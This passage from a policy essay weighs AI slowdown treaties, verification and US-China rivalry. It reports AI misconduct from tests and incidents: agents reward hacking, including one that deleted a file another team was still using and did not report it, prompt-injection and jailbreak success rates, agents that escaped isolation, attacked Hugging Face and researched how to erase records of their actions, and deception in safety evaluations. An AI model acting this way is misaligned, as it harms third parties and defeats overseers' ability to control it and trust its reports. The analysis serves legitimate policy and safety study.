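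|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| None | 6.0 months | Never starts |
| None, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months | Never starts |

The earlier estimate of China's compute falls between the second and third rows, so the agreement would last between 2.5 and 8 months.

Two countries with equally capable AI have no window by this definition, because whichever cheats is immediately ahead. An agreement between them is possible only if a small lead isn't decisive. The agreement could hold until month 12.4 if a country needed a 12-month lead to dominate the other, but it would never start if a six-month lead were enough.

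Cheaper monitoring would matter most to near-equal rivals. At half the cost, even the follower in the last row could be part of an agreement at the start. Harack argues that near-term research and policy can reduce both the cost of verification and the security worries it raises. Countries could also extend the agreement by committing to equal safety research and verifying that too. In Gan's main example, this lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent, and the agreement holds until month 25.5.

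These dates aren't forecasts, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. When the game uses the much higher risks from Gan's takeoff scenario, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. In that case, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, it fails almost at once.

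The game also assumes that every discovery is genuine, whereas real inspectors would face false alarms and ambiguous evidence. Its monitoring cost doesn't include the danger of letting a rival see inside one's data centres. The game treats a temporary lead as decisive, although the leader in Gan's main example would still finish first after restarting.

### Plan A and Plan S

The two best-known treaty designs differ mainly in whether AI development continues. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a "verified slowdown", with several companies in several countries advancing slowly. The AI Futures Project calls a long shutdown Plan S. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a detailed treaty for such a shutdown,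 which could last for decades.

| | Plan A | Plan S, as drafted in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | Each side's compute | AI chips, with governments also searching for undeclared ones |
| Inspected | Chips, data centres and training runs | Every site with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, and training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations |
| Banned | Training outside audited sites, and any frontier development from 2035 to 2040 | Training above 10^24 operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence or makes verification harder |
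| Other research on AI methods | Public | Allowed for safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars |

Neither plan targets ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that an H100 costs $40,000, so laptops and phones don't contain one. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first verification hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of a new data centre. If so, monitoring may be cheap relative to the stakes, though its cost can't be compared with Gan's figures because Gan's cost units have no dollar equivalent. Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, longer than any agreement in Gan's examples.

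The plans deal with thresholds becoming outdated in opposite ways. Plan A requires companies to publish their research so that nobody can hide a dangerous breakthrough, but a secret programme can read that research too. In the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures Project explains that the plan therefore heavily limits algorithmic progress and relies on adding compute, which a secret programme can't simply copy. This approach creates an overhang if the agreement collapses, and it works only as long as a small number of chips isn't enough to build something dangerous. A commenter replying to backslashN concluded from Anthropic's figures that Plan A's pause couldn't last as long as hoped.

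Scher and colleagues would also ban research into more efficient training. They need to, because if efficiency grew sixfold each year, then in about two and a half years 10^24 operations would be enough to build a model that takes 10^26 today. Keeping a 10^24 limit equally strict for three years would mean lowering it to 4.6 × 10^21, which is below the level at which their treaty starts to monitor training. But a ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on chips, which inspectors can count. The treaty would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

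### A hidden programme compared with an open race

A secret programme is better compared with the race that a treaty would replace than with careful work in the open, the comparison critics often make. A race can also have secret programmes, and many companies in it work at full speed, keep some of their best models to themselves and may lose control of their agents, as OpenAI did in July.

A secret programme would be much smaller than the race. The AI Futures Project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before Plan A took effect, it could start a secret programme with between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. If a leading company would otherwise have had a fifth of the world's compute, the programme would have 7 per cent as much as that company at the upper estimate. In Gan's model, research speed rises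 with the square root of compute, so the programme would advance about a quarter as fast as the company. Each step it took would have to be almost four times as dangerous as the company's to cancel the benefit of stopping that company, or 14 times as dangerous at the lower estimate. The treaty would also stop the other companies.

Inspectors also have more time to find a slow programme. At the discovery rate that deters cheating at the start of Gan's example, they would have a 32 per cent chance of finding a programme that needed one year to succeed and an 85 per cent chance of finding one that needed five.

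A secret programme would probably carry less risk of an accident than an open race, at least for several years. It could still let one country dominate the others. Under Plan S, even a very slow secret programme would eventually take the lead, because everyone else would have stopped. Scher and colleagues admit that world leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of such a programme and the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Under Plan A, the open projects would keep advancing for most of the period, so until the pause in 2035 a secret programme would have to catch up with projects that were still improving.

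The comparison favours a treaty less the longer governments wait. The AI Futures Project considers secret programmes much more worrying if Plan A begins after AI can already do the work of AI engineers, because a few stolen or hidden models could then continue the research themselves. It thinks starting a year before that point would be good enough, and starting earlier would be better.

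## Whether the developers who gain are less careful

Premise 3 of the objection is that the companies that gain from a restriction are less careful than the ones that stop. Most of the displaced work would probably go to companies that already operate openly. If one American company slows down alone, its customers and staff may move to another. If the whole United States slows down, Chinese laboratories such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) stand to gain.

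### What "less careful" could mean

A company can be careless in several ways, and some are much easier to observe than others:

| Possible meaning | How outsiders can judge it |
|---|---|
| Its models misbehave | Independent tests of released models |
| It tests little or hides the results | Safety reports, access for outside investigators |
| It is easy to steal from | Security audits and known breaches, often confidential |
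| It gives away dangerous models | Which weights it publishes, and what it removes first |
| The law asks little of it | Statutes, regulations and enforcement |
| It won't stop when something goes wrong | Past pauses, delays and withdrawn models |

Little public evidence exists about the theft of AI models, because companies keep their defences secret and may not notice a break-in. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that American companies can keep out state hackers, as does the Institute for Progress. Chinese companies may be no better at it. But theft from a company that is behind does less damage because its models are weaker, and a company that publishes its models' weights has little left to steal except unreleased models.

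### How often AI agents cheat

The best recent comparison of how models behave is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the American AI security company launched on 1 December 2026. One of its tests measures reward hacking, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and counted the share of runs in which the agent cheated:

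| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among them | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
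| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) names Z.ai and Moonshot among the developers of the open-weight models, so their models' cheating scores lie between 16.6 and 44.1 per cent. These models cheated at least four times as often as Anthropic's newest models and at least 20 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but less often than two other American models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. On this test, scores differed more among American models than between American and Chinese ones.

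Google's models alone cover most of the range of cheating rates. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 per cent for Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent for Opus 5.5. If one company's models can differ this much, a model's score is better evidence about how the company trained that model than about how careful the company is, let alone its country.

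The scores are also imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5, so any ratio based on its score could be wrong by a factor of two or three. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI companies.

Government testers have also caught the leading developers' models cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every capability evaluation run by Britain's AI Security Institute. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the institute's study of cybersecurity tasks tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The security firm Irregular found similar behaviour when it tested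 Z.ai's model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). These tests used different tasks from Gray Swan's, so the percentages can't be compared with its results.

### Safeguards and published weights

Open-weight models did much worse than closed ones in tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (东方财富网, 2026) reports that Gray Swan, given 15 attempts, hijacked Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7 per cent of the time and Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time. The worst result, 94.3 per cent, was for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which is also open-weight but from an American company, Nvidia.

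The safeguards on closed models can fail too. A single attempt to get help with biological weapons got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 2.9 per cent of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 6.2 per cent. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have a 77 per cent chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards at least once. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can notice repeated attempts and close the account. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer won't know. The Decoder quotes AISI's warning that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

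When UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks. (The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but the public versions have them on.) In September 2025, CAISI had found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. CAISI belongs to a government competing with China, but bias is unlikely to explain such a large difference. DeepSeek has since released several newer models.

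A careless developer with a weak model may add little danger. In the July test, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. On a set of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, while the strongest models succeeded on 20 on average.

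### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October, Moonshot deliberately weakened a new model before releasing its weights. The extra training that turned Kimi K3 into Kimi K3.1 Pro had also made it much better at hacking, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it that. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the ability to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the open-weight version's training but kept the general coding tasks.

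Moonshot then tested how well the cuts had worked. The model got a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to take control. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version on 81 per cent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports scores of 33.3 per cent for Kimi K3 and 85.7 per cent for DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, also measured by Moonshot. The cuts doubled the model's failure rate but undid only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3.

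Moonshot says open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. It argues that K3.1 Pro meets this standard because the model is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier takes the argument seriously but notes that outsiders can't check the comparison, since it uses Moonshot's internal test. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) connects Moonshot's curbs with growing fears about AI-assisted hacking.

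Moonshot AI promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November, and it has since published them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Anyone with enough hardware can now try to train the missing skills back in. Moonshot ran this experiment and published a result that made its own precaution look modest, which suggests it is not reckless, but a very cautious company would not have given away a model that can exploit four out of five of these flaws.

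### Accidents, openness and company ratings

Some of the most serious known AI accidents of 2026 happened at leading American companies. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They also researched how to fake or delete records of their actions.

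Models from Anthropic and Meta also escaped from tests and hacked real companies that summer, The Next Web (2026) reported. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes a British evaluation in which agents from the two leading companies took unauthorised actions online. Kimi K3's escape was minor by comparison. Testers had accidentally left its internet connection open, and it looked up a benchmark's answers. Yaron Singer, head of the firm Frontier, still considered Kimi K3 the more worrying model because the public could already download it without guardrails.

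These incidents don't show that American companies are less careful. American companies have the most capable models, so they would probably have the most serious accidents even if every developer took equal care. They also reveal more. OpenAI let METR's investigators work on its premises for six days and gave them transcripts of what the agents had done. A company that allows this can look less careful than one that doesn't disclose its accidents.

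Leading American companies are most clearly ahead in what they publish. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2, discussed at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), covers biological threats, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself and the company's internal use of the models. Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro with what Maier calls a launch post rather than a technical report. But Moonshot did publish a comparison of the model with and without the removed data, which other developers rarely do.

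The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, grades companies on all of this in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies got grades in the D range: xAI and Meta from the United States, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba from China. By these grades too, the main divide is between the top three and everyone else. The institute acknowledged in an earlier edition that its method may be unfair to Chinese companies, because publishing safety information is less customary in China and companies there rely more on government rules than on their own policies.

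### What Chinese rules cover

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required companies to assess and register any public service that could influence public opinion. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Under a technical standard from that year, which lists 31 risks, developers should test their models on at least 2,000 questions. Models must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions they should not answer. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

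In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, counted China's AI rules among the earliest and most detailed in the world. American federal law has no comparable rules. Chinese laboratories cannot release whatever they like, and their models show the effects of regulation. CAISI found heavy censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking's answers in Chinese, but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic.

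But most of the 31 risks concern politics, discrimination, commercial rights and privacy. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, although a dangerous model could do harm before its release. The measures don't require developers to check whether a model could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the rules offer the public little protection and mainly signal support for the industry's growth.

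China has addressed catastrophic risks mostly through voluntary measures. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed commitments to test their models, protect them and set up safety teams. These commitments don't set a level of risk at which a company must stop. Zhipu AI had made a stronger promise in May 2024, when it signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul and agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below limits set in advance.

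Chinese researchers do study these dangers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses models for hacking, manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and the ability to copy themselves. But the laboratory can't make companies act on its results.

American law does not require much more. California and the European Union go beyond the Interim Measures by requiring the largest developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. But the United States has no general federal equivalent, and President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on basic safety reporting as soon as he took office, as Arbel and Tokson recount. So Chinese developers probably have weaker legal duties on catastrophic risk, but the gap is narrower than critics of a slowdown tend to suggest.

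### Would a follower behave differently in the lead?

If Chinese developers are less careful because they are behind, they might change once they were ahead. The clearest example is publishing weights, which can win users for a follower but would give away a leader's advantage. Nvidia and Meta, which have trailed the leading American laboratories, have also published weights. A Chinese company that took the lead would have a good reason to keep its best model private, which would remove some of the extra risk of misuse.

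Moonshot's release principle lets it give away hacking ability that closed models already have, so it only makes sense for a follower. If American companies stopped improving their models, Moonshot would eventually have to stop improving its open models' hacking ability or abandon the principle. Stopping would be a form of negative leakage, but nobody knows which Moonshot would choose.

The leaders have also had the best opportunities to stop. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delayed training run are the clearest examples from 2026, and both companies could lose a few weeks without falling far behind. A company that is six months behind has less to gain from stopping, since its next model may be no more dangerous than one its rivals have already released.

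But being ahead doesn't guarantee caution. Arbel and Tokson argue that companies either face real pressure to neglect safety because of the idea of a race with China, or use that idea as a "convenient alibi" for doing so. They quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary of the US, which is in the lead, as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The race experiment described earlier found no reliable connection between falling behind and choosing the unsafe option.

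A developer's position can't fully explain how careful it is, either. xAI and Anthropic face the same American laws and the same Chinese competitors, yet their models cheat at very different rates. Safety research also takes years to build up. A Chinese laboratory that suddenly took the lead would have to handle the most dangerous models with less experience, even if it wanted to be careful.

### The fear of Chinese power

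Bessent's fear of a dominant China would remain even if Chinese laboratories were extremely careful. Vice President Vance has similarly worried that after a pause for safety, Americans could find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in Arbel and Tokson). The censorship that CAISI found in Kimi K2 Thinking is relevant to this fear of authoritarian control, as is how the Chinese government would use a military lead. Safer Chinese AI could even increase that danger, because a government can do more with a system that reliably follows its orders.

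The break-even formula also gives different results for accident risk and authoritarian control. Someone worried only about Chinese domination would set h, the danger of American work, to zero, so any leakage to China would make a restriction harmful. An official in Beijing worried only about American domination could make the same calculation with the countries reversed.

Most people care about both dangers and have to weigh them against each other. Suppose a restriction lowered the probability of an AI catastrophe by 10 percentage points but raised the probability of lasting Chinese domination by 20. The restriction would be worthwhile only to someone who considered that domination less than half as bad as the catastrophe. No safety test can settle how bad each outcome would be. Sharing safety research with China would reduce the accident risk but not the fear of Chinese power.

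### How large the danger ratio could be

If cheating rates measured the danger of accidents and misuse, Gray Swan's results would give these figures for break-even leakage, h/k:

| Who stops | Who takes up the work | Danger ratio (k/h) | Break-even leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | xAI | 64 | 2% |
| OpenAI | Z.ai or Moonshot | 21–55 | 2–5% |
| Anthropic | Z.ai or Moonshot | 4–11 | 9–25% |
| Anthropic | OpenAI | 0.2 | Over 100% |
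| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Z.ai or Moonshot | 1.0–2.8 | 36–96% |

The last row uses a simple average of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7. It gives xAI as much weight as each of its larger rivals, which is probably too much. If xAI did 10 per cent of the four companies' work and the others 30 per cent each, the ratio would be 1.9 to 4.9.

The table shows that if OpenAI stops alone and the work goes to xAI, almost any leakage cancels the benefit, even though the work stays in the United States. A national rule would bind xAI too, so the developers it stopped would on average be much less careful than OpenAI. The objection is therefore stronger against voluntary restraint by the most careful company than against a national law.

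But cheating on everyday tasks is a poor measure of catastrophic danger. A model that cheats 50 times as often is not necessarily 50 times as likely to escape human control, and no company yet knows how to rule out such an escape for much more capable models. Differences in catastrophic risk may well be smaller than the differences in these scores. In Gan's two-country scenario, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If both started with the same knowledge and have equally capable AI, this implies that the follower's risk is about 1.7 times the leader's after one year and almost 3 times after two.

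This evidence seems consistent with a ratio between about 1 and 5 for accidents under a national restriction, which puts break-even leakage between about 20 and 100 per cent. These figures are a judgement, not a measurement. The ratio for misuse could be higher, since Chinese companies give away models that cannot be withdrawn once released. If one company stops alone, the ratio could be below 1 or well above 10, depending on which rival gains.

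The ratio would also rise during a long restriction, because Chinese developers' work would become more dangerous as they approached the frontier. So with the same companies and the same leakage, a pause of a few months could lower the total danger, but a pause of several years could raise it.

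## Whether restrictions make the rivalry between states worse

Even if none of the restricted work moved elsewhere, a restriction could raise the danger by making rival governments more hostile to each other. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the more teams fear a rival winning, the less care they take. A restriction that increased hostility between the United States and China could therefore make developers in both countries less careful.

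### The security dilemma

When a state tries to protect itself, its rival may see a threat and respond in kind, which leaves both less secure. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. For example, a country might build a missile shield to protect its cities. Its rival then fears that its own missiles will no longer deter an attack, and builds more.

Governments may misjudge each other's AI programmes even more easily. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two countries can therefore each believe it is falling behind the other.

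A rival state should draw opposite conclusions from export controls and domestic pauses. An export control weakens the rival and costs the home country only some sales, so a government that wants dominance has as much reason to impose one as a government that fears accidents. A pause reduces the home country's own lead, which a government that wants dominance would be reluctant to give up.

Whether a signal can change the rival's decision depends on what each country wants. In Gan's treaty game, a country does better by continuing AI development whatever its rival does, so reassurance doesn't help without inspections. That result depends on Gan's assumption that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one country continues and 40 per cent if both do. If it were 40 per cent in either case, a country's payoff would be 2.2 from continuing alone and 2.5 from a joint pause. Each country would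 then prefer to pause if it was more than two thirds sure that the other would too. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

Suppose Beijing starts out thinking it equally likely that the United States wants safety, and would keep to a joint pause, or wants dominance, and would not. The chances in the two middle columns below are invented. The last column shows what Beijing should believe after seeing each policy:

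| American policy | Chance of this policy if the US wants safety | Chance if the US wants dominance | Beijing's belief that the US wants safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic pause, no chip controls | 30% | 3% | 91% |
| Domestic pause and chip controls | 30% | 17% | 64% |
| Chip controls, no pause | 40% | 80% | 33% |

Only a pause without controls makes Beijing more than two-thirds confident that its rival isn't seeking dominance. Adding controls weakens the signal, because even a government that wants dominance can safely pause if the other side can't catch up. In practice, Beijing would also be less reassured by a pause it couldn't verify.

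### China's reply to Amodei

Amodei's September essay proposed an AI slowdown together with tighter controls. He wanted the American government to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, act against smugglers and limit Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that America wants "technological hegemony".

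The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, also interviewed three researchers. Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, objected that Amodei is openly trying to widen the American lead over China while accepting that pacing will eventually require China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

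A state newspaper presumably chose researchers who agreed with the government, and Stan notes that the ministry treated one executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy. But two months later the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, as Amodei had asked. Officials in Beijing who had read the essay as a preview of American policy were right on that point, whether or not Anthropic influenced the rule.

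It is less clear whether the controls turned Beijing against the slowdown. China's foreign ministry also dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering, so it might have rejected even a plan without controls, and nobody has offered China such a plan.

### Retaliation and older plans

China's limits on mineral exports are the clearest case of retaliation. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States expanded its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to America. Manufacturers use these materials in electronics and weapons. In autumn 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and within two weeks China announced much broader limits on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The two governments suspended both measures on 30 October 2025, according to TBPN Digest's interview summary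 *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025).

A government that acts within days of a restriction, and backs down when the other side does, is almost certainly responding to that restriction. But American technology controls did not cause every Chinese limit on minerals. China's rare earth limits of April 2025 came two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, which are the more likely cause, although the Cairo Review counts rare earths among China's retaliation for the technology controls.

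The evidence that restrictions increased China's state funding for chips is mixed. China planned for self-sufficiency long before 2022, so the controls can't have created the policy. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says they "turbocharged" it. That claim fits Chinese equipment makers' rising market share better than their research spending, whose growth had slowed.

China's pressure on companies to avoid American chips looks least like retaliation, because it increased after the United States had loosened its controls. Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Beijing may have learned from the earlier controls not to rely on American suppliers, in which case loosening them came too late to help.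 Or it may have wanted its own chip industry all along.

The United States and China exchanged restrictions in 2025, but then reached a truce instead of continuing to escalate. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) describes the truce as fragile. By the end of 2025, the United States was holding back new export controls and sanctions, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting it. China's retaliation therefore seems to have deterred further American restrictions for about a year.

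That ended on 16 November 2026 with the American rule on remote access to chips. The next day China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted but asked it to return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

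### Do controls prevent a deal or make one possible?

The Cairo Review argues that American controls have blocked progress on international AI safety rules, which can't work globally without China. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV warned before the autumn talks that safety discussions could become another attempt to contain China.

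The distrust may extend beyond chips. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts the columnist telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Someone who thinks this way might see any arms agreement with America as a trap for the weaker side.

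Salib, writing with Simon Goldstein, draws the opposite conclusion about controls. They would threaten China with throttling to bring it into a deal in which both countries pace their AI development. The obvious targets are chips and rented compute, which the United States already restricts.

A threat of this kind works only if it comes with a promise, because Chinese leaders gain nothing by signing if they expect to lose access to American compute either way. Amodei asks for tighter controls now to protect the American lead, but Salib's strategy requires a government willing to hold back some controls, or lift them, once China agrees to slow down.

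The United States has so far used its controls differently. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that it gave up some of its leverage by allowing sales of the H200 and got little in return. The United States then tightened the rules in November 2026 without any known offer to relax them in exchange for a slowdown.

How much the threat is worth depends on China's chip industry. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how many times as much compute the United States would have as Chinese firms under two policies. In the transactional one, Chinese firms rent compute through American cloud companies. Strict enforcement closes off rentals and smuggling and ends H200 sales:

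| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Relative to America's total, strict enforcement would leave Chinese firms with about 40 per cent less compute in 2027 than the transactional policy would. By 2030 the difference would be about 70 per cent if China's chip production grew slowly and 40 per cent if it grew quickly. Carrying out the threat of strict enforcement would therefore still hurt China even if its chip production grew quickly. But in that case China would have a fifth as much compute as the United States under the strictest controls, up from a twelfth in 2027, and might feel able to refuse.

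China can make threats too, and it has already used its power over minerals successfully once. Rhodium Group expects the United States to end up somewhere between the two policies, partly because officials fear Chinese retaliation. Beijing may notice that hesitation and doubt that the United States would carry out the threat, in which case the strategy could produce a trade fight and no slowdown.

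### The talks of late 2026

Chip controls have not stopped the United States and China from making narrow agreements about AI. In November 2024, two years after the first broad controls, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay from China Focus, treats this agreement as a modest starting point for cooperation.

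Official contact on AI safety then largely stopped until September 2026. At a meeting with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. The talks did not cover export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Four days later China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their existing trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

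A summit in Washington that week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep humans in charge of them (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

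The new American chip rule came three days before the presidents met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November. They were friendly in public but left the chip disputes unresolved (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. They are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

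The Shenzhen agreement suggests that controls don't make all cooperation impossible. But it requires little of either side, since neither government is likely to want machines starting wars on their own. A pacing deal would require both countries to give up capabilities they want. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considered a sweeping slowdown agreement unlikely but thought the two leaders might cooperate on a few of the most dangerous risks.

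The United States, like China, is an obstacle to a broader deal. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). China gives up little by taking this position as long as nobody proposes a specific limit, but Xi's call makes it harder to argue that China refuses even to discuss safety.

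Thorbecke wanted the safety talks kept apart from the economic contest, so that neither government could use a catastrophic risk as leverage. The governments have only half followed this advice, discussing AI within trade consultations but leaving export controls out. Excluding the controls may protect the incident channel from arguments about chips. It also rules out Salib's exchange for now, because the United States can't offer to relax controls in return for a slowdown if the talks don't cover controls.

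### Does talk of a race create one?

Some critics think describing AI development as a race does as much harm as any particular restriction. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental work. Rendall and colleagues, who quote both, judge that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American officials risk provoking the race they say they are responding to.

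Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. When one country invests to keep up, the other takes this as proof of aggressive intent and spends more. Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", according to The Cairo Review.

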